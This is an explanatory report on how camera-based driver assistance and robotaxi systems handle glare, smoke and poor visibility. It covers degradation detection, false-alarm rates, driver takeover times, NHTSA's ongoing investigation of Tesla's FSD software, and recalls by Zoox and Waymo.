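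Comparing today's robotaxis does not settle the question either. Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers. The two figures count different kinds of crash, and the companies also differ in their maps, routes and experience. Koopman's *To Lidar or Not To Lidar* describes lidar as only part of the question, and probably not the most important part. Axios also describes the debate as open, because rapid progress in AI could prove Waymo wrong.

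There is a strong case for adding a second kind of sensor to handle difficult light. Better AI may find a pedestrian in a noisy image, but not in a saturated part of one, and lens flare does not affect radar. A camera-only car might still be safe in such light if it always recognised that it could not see and slowed down in time, but it would drive more slowly or operate less often than its competitors.

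### Restricting where and when the car drives

A developer can also narrow the car's operating conditions to keep it away from light it cannot handle. Companies restrict routes for other reasons as well. For example, Tesla's plans for expanding its robotaxi service include screening for dangerous railway crossings, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026).

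Restricting when and where a car drives works well for low sun because the sun's position is predictable. A developer could adopt the limit that the US braking standard sets for its own tests, and keep the car from driving when the sun is below 15 degrees and within 25 degrees of its line of travel. At a latitude of 45 degrees, around the equinox, the sun is below 15 degrees for nearly an hour and a half after sunrise and again before sunset. If streets ran equally in all directions, a car would face within 25 degrees of the sun on about 14% of them. A robotaxi could often plan a route that avoids these streets, but it could not plan for an ambulance's flashing lights or a sudden reflection from a wet road. A ban on night driving would cost a robotaxi company a large share of its business.

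Developers can prevent a driver assistance system from switching on in bad light, or limit its speed. A lower speed at night gives the system more time to react within the reach of the headlights. Preventing the system from switching on is less certain to help, because the driver may make the same trip by hand in the same light. It improves safety only if the driver handles those conditions better alone than with the system.

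### Recognising that the camera cannot see

Degradation detection measures signs of trouble in the sensor data and compares them with a threshold. Low contrast across the image can indicate fog or stray light, and a large saturated patch can mean that the sun is shining into the lens. A region that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt or ice. Confidence scores from the perception model that fall or swing from frame to frame suggest that the image is becoming harder to interpret. If the car has lidar, the software can also check whether the camera is missing objects that the lidar detects.

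All of these signals can mislead. An empty road at night also has low contrast. Uncertainty may stay low in a washed-out region, because a model that detects no object there has no detection to score. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's camera checks found nothing wrong.

Aher's degradation detector shows how software can combine such evidence. A neural network examines a single image and estimates the severity *s* of 12 kinds of degradation, each from 0 to 1. The software then calculates a health score:

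health = (1 − *s*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*w*₁₂

The weight *w* is larger for more dangerous kinds of degradation, at 1.65 for glare and 1.30 for low light. Glare with a severity of 0.3 gives a health score of 0.56 (0.7 to the power of 1.65). Low light of the same severity gives 0.63, and the two together give 0.35. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe fault can make the whole score low.

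Aher suggests normal operation at scores of 0.9 or above. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the car might leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead or check the camera against other sensors. Below 0.6, it might alert the driver, ask them to take over, or bring itself to a safe stop. Developers would need to adjust these limits for each car.

To test the health score, Aher added increasing amounts of each degradation to driving images. Seven of the 12 kinds eventually cut YOLOv8's detection score by at least 20%, and in all seven the health score fell below a warning threshold of 0.8 first. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale. This lead is measured in severity rather than time, and a car that turns a corner into full glare may go through every level of severity within a frame or two.

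For the other five kinds, including glare, YOLOv8 never lost 20%, but the health score still triggered a warning. By the formula, glare with a severity of just 0.13 is enough to trigger one. The health score gave an early warning of every detection failure, but it also gave warnings that this detector did not need. YOLOv8's own confidence could not replace it, because confidence closely followed the detection score but did not fall far enough to give a warning before detection failed.

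There is less evidence from real images. Aher's software recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84% without further training, but this test did not include glare or darkness. *VALISENS* (2025), a project on cooperative automated driving, developed a monitor for bad weather, blocked lenses and damaged image sensors. In its tests, the mean average precision of a camera detector fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. A monitor that could reliably distinguish these levels would justify slowing the car down.

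### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate degradation detector gives mostly false alarms when blinding light is rare. Suppose a car drives along 100,000 road segments, 100 of which have blinding light. The detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It gives 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones (2% of 99,900), so about one alarm in 22 is true.

If each segment is a tenth of a mile long, the total is 10,000 miles, which Musk says an average person drives in a year. The driver would get nearly six alarms a day, but only about one true alarm every four days. Many drivers would probably start to ignore the alarms. Aher warns that too many false warnings erode drivers' trust and make the system less available. A robotaxi that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every five miles.

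Designers therefore have a strong reason to make the detector less sensitive. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 70% of the blinding segments but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Total alarms fall from 2,093 to 170, or about one every two days, and 70 of those are true. But the detector now misses 30 blinding segments instead of 5, and on those the car may drive on at full speed without a warning.

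Customers also dislike alerts. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla in a letter about statements that a coming update would bring fewer "nags" for driver attention. These alerts concern the driver rather than the camera, but companies face similar commercial pressure to reduce camera alerts.

Extra information can reduce false alarms while missing fewer blinding segments than a stricter threshold would. Suppose the software uses the clock, a map and the car's heading to pick out 5,000 segments where the car faces a low sun, and these include 90 of the 100 blinding segments. Running the original detector only on those 5,000 gives about 86 true alarms and 98 false ones. It misses about 14 blinding segments, compared with 30 under the stricter threshold. Most of those 14 would be cases that the sun's position cannot predict, such as flashing lights.

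The car's response can also vary with the strength of the evidence. Easing off the accelerator has little downside, so a weak sign of glare can justify it. A full stop or a request for the driver to take over needs stronger evidence.

### How long drivers need to take over

A warning helps only if the driver can act on it in time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take over from automated systems. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

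At 120 km/h, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds, the average time a driver takes to resume control. That distance is well beyond the reach of the average low beam, so the driver may reach an unlit obstacle before starting to brake.

Drivers take longer to take over control when traffic is heavy or they have been doing something else. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. In another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and Liang and colleagues stress that takeover times have a long tail. If the older readers' times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, one in 20 would need more than about 7.8 seconds.

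Takeover times from real cars can be much shorter than those from simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Many of these drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the figure may not apply to ordinary owners. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that much of the earlier research relied on simulators, and that speed alone does not make a takeover safe because the driver must also understand the situation.

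*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) lists 18 variables that influence takeover time. They cover the driver, the car, the alert, other tasks, other road users and the urgency of the situation, but not lighting. A prediction based on these variables may well be too short for a driver who looks up from a phone into a low sun.

Giving drivers more notice to take over generally helps, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues say that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a safety margin.

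GM wants to avoid sudden takeover requests. Its planned motorway system would keep driving even if the driver fell asleep, and would start a countdown about ten minutes before the driver had to take over. If the driver did not respond, the car would leave the motorway and stop safely beyond the exit. A car can predict low sun ten minutes ahead, but not glare from an ambulance around the next bend, so it would have to handle sudden glare without the driver's help.

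Slowing down is usually the best first response. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* suggests that a robot should slow down and look again from new positions when too much of its view is unreliable. This could also work for a car, since glare often shifts as the viewing angle changes. Stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous because another car may hit the stopped one, as the two Fords did. To reach a safer place, the car has to keep sensing the road while its camera is impaired. Dolgov described a Waymo car that caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove and drove itself back to its depot using its remaining sensors. A camera-only car can still use its side and rear cameras, which may face away from the sun, but it has no other kind of sensor to cover the road ahead.

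## What has the US investigation of Tesla's software in glare and fog found?

NHTSA has found that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) warned drivers late or not at all in crashes in glare, fog and dust. The investigation is still open, and the agency has not decided whether the software has a safety defect. The public record of the investigation consists mainly of short summaries and two long requests for information. The requests show what evidence NHTSA wants about Tesla's updates, but they do not establish that Tesla did anything wrong.

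### How the investigation began

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed degradation detection at the same time and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Without radar as a backup, it became more important for the software to detect when the camera could not see.

In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA has not said so. NHTSA has since asked Tesla what led to each update of this kind.

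On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million cars, after identifying four crashes. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it estimates covers 3.2 million cars.

NHTSA's earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot led to a recall that addressed driver engagement. Michael Brooks, head of the non-profit Center for Auto Safety, said the agency was then "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". Krisher (2024) reports in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* that the new investigation focuses on what FSD itself can do.

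That focus has since narrowed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026, the alleged defect has been that the degradation detection fails to identify a degraded state and warn the driver. The main question is now whether it does so in time, rather than how well the perception model detects obstacles in glare.

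### The fatal crash in Arizona

Of the nine crashes now under investigation, the Arizona crash has the most detailed public account. Two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic, according to a police statement reported by KQED, a Californian broadcaster. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene. The Tesla was travelling at high speed, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

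Police put the crash just after 5 p.m. on November 27, while NHTSA dates it to November 28. Both may be right, because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time. The sun would have been very low, since it sets there at about 5:15 p.m. in late November. Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road. Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* quotes police as saying that the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and that glare also contributed to the earlier collision. Police did not charge the driver.

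This is stronger evidence that light contributed than exists for most of the crashes described earlier. But the Toyota was also stationary on a fast road, and other driver assistance systems have failed to brake for vehicles in that situation regardless of the light. No published test appears to show how the same car and software would have responded at noon. Even a timely warning might not have helped much, because the driver was also facing the sun.

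### The other eight crashes

Much less is public about the other crashes. Three of the original four involved Model 3s and happened between March and May 2024, according to Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes*. NHTSA later added five more. Its table lists crash report numbers for only three of those five and cites information from the manufacturer for the other two.

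NHTSA says that glare, fog and airborne dust are among the conditions involved, but it has not said how many of the nine crashes involved each. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla blacks out almost everything in the original crash reports, so they are of little help.

Even the number of injuries is unclear. NHTSA published a table of the harm when it opened the investigation, and an updated one in March 2026:

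| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with an injury | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

Two injury crashes should mean at least two people injured. In 2026, NHTSA may have counted the fatal crash as an injury crash too, which it had not done in 2024, without counting the person who died among the injured. Or it may have added a new injury crash without updating the number of people injured. News reports such as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* give one death and one injury, which matches the rows that count people. The safest summary is one death and at least one injury.

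### Late warnings and missed vehicles

NHTSA's central finding is that, in the crashes it has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned of more crashes from Tesla's answers, presumably the five it added to the first four. It says that in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

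In those crashes, the perception model missed the vehicle, and the degradation detection did not warn the driver in time that the model had become unreliable. A driver who saw no vehicle or warning on the screen could have concluded that the road was clear.

NHTSA has not published how many seconds before each crash the alerts came. By a rough calculation, a driver travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h) needs an alert 140 metres, or about 5.2 seconds, before the obstacle to stop in time. The driver would cover 73 metres before braking, assuming the average response time of 2.72 seconds in the analysis that Liang and colleagues cite, and another 67 metres while braking at the FHWA's rate for an average driver. A driver who was already watching the road and reacted in 1.1 seconds would still need about 3.6 seconds of warning.

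The finding is still preliminary. NHTSA writes that the available data "raise concerns" about the system, and it upgraded the investigation to examine those concerns further. It has not said how often the same software warned drivers in time to prevent a crash, and a set of crashes would not include those cases.

### What the update might have changed

Tesla examined the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its updated degradation detection "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, because an earlier alert might have led to a slower impact, or changed nothing if the driver did not respond.

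The result also suggests that the update would not have helped in the other six. Tesla had an incentive to present its update favourably, so the true number is probably not much higher than three, unless the recordings were too poor to judge some of the crashes. Even if these nine crashes were a random sample of all such crashes, the share in which the update would have helped could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, because the sample is so small.

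These crashes also cannot show whether the update made anything worse, because the previous version failed to prevent a crash in all nine. Finding a regression, where the previous version warned the driver and the updated one does not, requires examining drives that ended safely.

NHTSA is nevertheless concerned about the degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". It does not explain why it includes the updated version. Tesla's analysis implies that none of the nine cars had the update, so they provide no direct evidence of how it performs on the road. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. These could reveal more about the update if any of those cars had it.

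In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, so it could not sort crashes by whether they happened before or after the update.

### Crashes that may be missing

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing all FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods.

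The agency was already examining Tesla's reporting more generally. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance within one or five days of learning of them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 Tesla reports that the agency suspects were late, including at least one of the nine visibility crashes. The agency asks about data outages, faulty communication modules in cars, and older data that Tesla had to reprocess to find crashes it had missed. A report filed long after a crash does not prove that Tesla broke the rules, because the company may not have learned of the crash until later.

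Missing crash reports can make an update look better or worse than it is. Suppose crashes in glare fell by 20%, from 20 in the year before an update to 16 in the year after, over the same distance driven. If Tesla found only half of the earlier crashes but all of the later ones, the count would rise by 60%, from 10 to 16. If it found all of the earlier crashes but only half of the later ones, the count would fall by 60%, from 20 to 8.

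### The photon-count claim

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. They amount to a list of the evidence a regulator might want about such an update. Several concern a feature Tesla calls "direct photon count".

According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare. Judging by its name, the feature appears to use raw sensor values rather than processed images. Using raw values cannot recover saturated detail or remove flare, so the feature may well reduce the problem but is unlikely to eliminate it.

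NHTSA asks in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how far the feature reduces the effects of glare, and which hardware and software versions have it. It also requests test results in reduced visibility, with dates and the names of the engineering teams. NHTSA asks how performance differs between new and older cars because a demonstration on a new car would be weak evidence of how an older one with a different camera or computer performs.

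For each crash, Tesla must also assess whether the feature would have improved detection and the car's response. Tesla could do this by running the new software on data recorded before the crash. But if the car saved only processed video, the raw values the new software needs may be gone. If Tesla can't make an assessment, NHTSA asks it to explain why.

### "Radar Saves Us" and "regressions"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments.

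The document does not appear to be public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching cases that cameras miss, while acknowledging that its contents are unknown. The document's title fits that reading, but it could also refer to a few selected incidents or to an argument that other Tesla engineers rejected. The test records would be better evidence than the title.

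NHTSA also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a term it says Tesla often uses in internal documents as a measure of performance. The term could cover every scene in which the updated model does worse, or only those in which the car would have crashed. A developer could also report zero regressions on average if gains in some scenes outweighed losses in others. NHTSA asks whether the definition has changed over time, since a change could make the count fall without any improvement in the software.

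In the same request, the agency asks for any comparisons between versions and any tests in reduced visibility from before or after Tesla removed radar. The public accounts have not separated the effect of removing radar from that of later changes, and this material could help do so.

### Detection distance and the time to a warning

NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. It also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ.

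A detection distance is useful because an engineer can compare it with a stopping distance. At 60 mph, a car with automatic braking needs about 66 metres to stop on a dry road. If its system detected a stopped car at 150 metres in clear light but only 50 metres in glare, it could not stop in time from that speed in glare. However, NHTSA's request does not specify the object to be detected, and a lorry is much easier to detect than a pedestrian in dark clothes. Its list of conditions also omits darkness, in line with NHTSA's view that headlights may overcome it.

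The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility after the obscurity first comes into view, how soon it then alerts the driver, how long after the alert it switches itself off, and whether the car slows down or takes other action. In the earlier example, the driver needed an alert 5.2 seconds before the obstacle. If the system took another 2.5 seconds to recognise the glare and issue the alert, the glare would have to begin more than 200 metres before the obstacle for the alert to come in time.

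For each crash, NHTSA asks how many alerts were visual, how many were visual with sound, and how many were not shown to the driver. The last count could show whether the software detected a problem without warning the driver, which would need a different fix from software that never detected the problem.

### Hits, misses and false braking

Two of Tesla's updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", appear to be classifiers, software that sorts scenes by whether they should trigger a failsafe response. For each, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers a response, which would let its staff check whether the "glare" examples resemble the glare in the crashes.

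The agency wants four counts from each classifier: correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. An invented example shows why it needs all four. Suppose Tesla tested two versions on 1,000 scenes in which the camera could not see well and 10,000 clear ones:

| | Previous version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 820 |
| Misses | 100 | 180 |
| False alarms | 300 | 50 |
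| Correct silences | 9,700 | 9,950 |
| Share of all scenes judged correctly | 96.4% | 97.9% |

The updated version produces 83% fewer false alarms and classifies more scenes correctly overall, but it misses 80% more of the scenes where the camera cannot see well. A developer could truthfully advertise the first two results without mentioning the third.

NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off, requesting details of every change it made since April 1, 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, including any effect on missed detections. The period begins almost eight months before the Arizona crash, so Tesla's answer could show whether it had made the software less cautious before then. NHTSA has not said that Tesla did so.

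It also asks whether Tesla changed the classifiers' thresholds because of the photon-count feature. Engineers who expected better images might have made the classifiers less sensitive. That would be reasonable if the images had improved as much as expected, but otherwise drivers would get fewer warnings in glare that still impaired the model.

### The change from red to yellow

In 2024, an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA treats the change as established and asks why it was made, and for any studies of whether drivers still noticed and responded to the alert.

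Drivers may tune out frequent false alerts, which is a plausible reason to make the alert quieter. But a driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime and cannot see a yellow message, so the change may have affected drivers who needed the alert more than attentive ones. NHTSA has not said whether the change contributed to any of the nine crashes.

The agency also asks whether drivers can dismiss or turn off each alert, and what confidence level triggers it. An update could change how many drivers react without changing the classifier, so testing the classifier alone would not cover this change.

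Drivers might also be slower to take over if they believe public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk about the system rather than the warnings in Tesla's manual. NHTSA lists 15 examples of these statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

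### Expected and actual crash reduction

NHTSA asks Tesla how much it expected each relevant change to reduce the crash rate, and how much the rate fell. The agency had asked the same questions in November 2024. Comparing the two figures shows how well Tesla predicts the effect of an update, as well as how well the update worked. If Tesla expected a 50% reduction and achieved 10%, its other predictions would deserve less trust.

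Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. NHTSA asks for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by software version or lighting conditions. It could not calculate the crash rate in glare before and after an update from those figures alone. A mild winter with less low sun on busy roads, or a change in how often drivers used FSD, could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

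The two requests also define the relevant crashes differently. In 2024, a crash counted if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. In 2026 the window is 15 seconds, which excludes crashes where the driver took control 20 seconds beforehand. But the new definition also includes crashes where someone identified reduced visibility only afterward, which could add cases. A different number of crashes in Tesla's two responses would therefore not necessarily mean that safety had changed.

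Finally, NHTSA asks whether Tesla plans a recall for each change and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. This is a standard question that also appeared in the 2024 request, and it does not indicate that the agency has decided to seek a recall.

### Tesla's position

Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. This is consistent with FSD's status as a driver assistance system, but it does not address NHTSA's concern that drivers may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they needed to intervene.

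Musk told Electrek's editor that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". According to Electrek, he accepted in the same exchange that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes. This exchange does not establish whether the radar that Tesla removed would have prevented any of the nine crashes, particularly those with stationary vehicles, which radar often fails to distinguish from the road.

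Tesla executives said on an earnings call in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility issues and was still working with NHTSA. Transport Topics does not report how many vehicles were changed or give details of the new cameras. If the new hardware accounts for much of the improvement, cars that received only the software would benefit less.

The company also settled a lawsuit that Story's daughter brought over the Arizona crash. The terms are confidential, and a settlement does not establish who was at fault.

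### The case in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, and failing to respond fully can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. No response appears to be public, but Tesla may still have complied, because a company can ask for more time and request confidential treatment of what it submits. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation. According to Electrek, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case.

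Meanwhile, Tesla has continued to release new versions. The latest in August was v14.3.7, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026). *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) reports that cars with the older Hardware 3 computer were running a separate version, v14.1 Lite. NHTSA will need to find out which versions have the updated degradation detection and the photon-count feature, and whether those features work equally well on both kinds of hardware. By the time it decides, many of the cars may be running software written after it asked its questions.

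## How do regulators oversee a software fix?

In the United States, a manufacturer can change a car's perception model without permission. NHTSA acts only afterwards, if it suspects a safety defect. Europe, China and many other markets require approval before some updates reach cars. Under either system, the public rarely sees evidence that a fix works.

### From a crash report to a recall

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale or software updates before release. Very few of the standards concern perception. FMVSS 127 will set a minimum level of performance for automatic emergency braking in the dark, but no standard sets a detection rate for an automated driving system.

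NHTSA can still act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even in a car that meets every standard. An investigation may start with a mandatory crash report, as in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It can also start with media reports, as in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

In the first stage, the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA staff collect records and question the manufacturer. They either close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which usually adds vehicle tests and more detailed questions. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's software in glare and fog has reached this second stage. The first stage alone can take years. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation it had opened four years earlier, citing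 a low demonstrated hazard.

A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it must first announce an initial decision and hear the manufacturer's reply. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from an investigation. They then report regularly on how many vehicles have been fixed. If NHTSA doubts that the fix is adequate, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

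A company can fix its software before it files a recall. Waymo updated its robotaxis on November 17, 2025, to stop them from passing school buses. A week later, Topka (2025) asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had made an appropriate software fix. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, that all the affected vehicles already had the update.

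Manufacturers sometimes fix software without a recall. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports that Tesla had improved the software's ability to detect obstacles and to recognize when snow or condensation blocks a camera. NHTSA decided the incidents were too rare and minor to justify a recall. That decision may well have been reasonable, but it means there is no recall report, so the public learns less about the fix.

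### The Zoox smoke recall

A recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows how quickly a company can fix a visibility problem and how little it has to publish. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no traffic cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters closed two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox identified no injuries.

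The dates below come from Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) and an amended version filed eight days later:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 20 | The car enters the fire scene |
| June 22 | Zoox starts to investigate and to develop an update |
| June 25 | Zoox notifies NHTSA |
| July 7 | Zoox's safety committee decides on a recall |
| July 8 | Zoox files its report, with the update still to come |
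| July 15 | Zoox releases the update to all 105 affected systems |
| July 16 | Zoox amends its report, and NHTSA acknowledges the recall |

The update took 25 days, during which Zoox strengthened its existing measures to keep cars away from active fires. Zoox had to report the incident to NHTSA under the exemption programme that allows its unconventional cars on the road. The federal crash-reporting rules might not have covered an incident without a collision.

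Zoox left the cause field blank in both versions of its report and described the defect only as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Several faults fit that description. The perception model may have failed to recognise the smoke, or recognised it too late, or the planner may have treated smoke as something the car could drive through. The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected something, but Zoox does not say whether this was smoke, a fire engine or a person. Retraining the model would help with the first two faults but not the third.

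Zoox writes that the update "enhances existing capability", so the earlier software could already detect some smoke. Zoox gives no test results, so a reader cannot tell how many smoke scenes it tried, how early the updated software responds, or whether the software now brakes for harmless steam. The standard form has fields for how the remedy differs from the recalled part and when the manufacturer introduced it, but none for how well the remedy works.

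Zoox found no other event of this kind, so a period without incidents after the update would be weak evidence that the update worked. The affected software had been in use for 58 days when the incident happened. If incidents occurred at random about once every 58 days, a fleet without the update would still have a 60% chance of going the next 30 days without one.

In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), NHTSA asked Zoox to check the details and reminded the company of its duties. Zoox must not sell a product with a known defect before remedying it, a rule that has little effect on a company that keeps all its robotaxis. It must also file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. NHTSA did not assess the update in the letter, but it may have seen more evidence in private, since Zoox describes ongoing conversations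 about the severity, frequency and root causes of the incident.

### "Functional insufficiency"

On the day Zoox filed its first report, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

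Morrison, the agency's administrator, called this failure a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Engineers say a system has a functional insufficiency when it works as designed but is not capable enough for the situations it meets. A perception model that misses a fire engine behind flashing lights, for example, may have no broken part and no programming error. Morrison's use of the term made it harder for a developer to argue that such a miss is just bad luck.

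The letter is a warning rather than a rule. In it, NHTSA called on developers to focus on the problem immediately and threatened enforcement against those that do not address significant safety concerns. The agency planned to meet with developers by the end of July, but it set no test, detection rate or deadline for a fix.

NHTSA may set performance standards for automated vehicles. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces work on these standards and on the first major federal safety guidance for AV developers since 2017. US law requires the standards to be objective, which in practice means that different testers should get the same result. That could be difficult to achieve in tests with smoke or glare. The tests in FMVSS 127 already exclude low sun and fog, and a new standard with the same exclusions would not cover the failures discussed here.

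### Restricting driving while engineers build the fix

Because a robotaxi company controls its whole fleet, it can keep its cars out of conditions they handle poorly. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company began installing an update on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The recall covered 3,871 systems.

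Like Zoox, Waymo left the cause field blank, but it gave a partial explanation elsewhere in the report. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the new remedy was not ready when the company announced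 the recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

The June update was not enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes, but it may still have helped, because the later incidents may have a different cause from those in May. California was able to act quickly because driverless cars need a state permit, whereas NHTSA issues no general permit that it could withdraw.

### Did the Autopilot recall work?

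Tesla's Autopilot recall is the main example of a large software remedy that NHTSA went on to question. On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy had five parts:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, to reduce confusion about whether it was steering
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
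- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot came on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot because of the recall and opened a recall query to assess the remedy (NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*). By then it knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the car hit something in its path in nine of these crashes and lost grip or spun in six. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering but not the cruise control.

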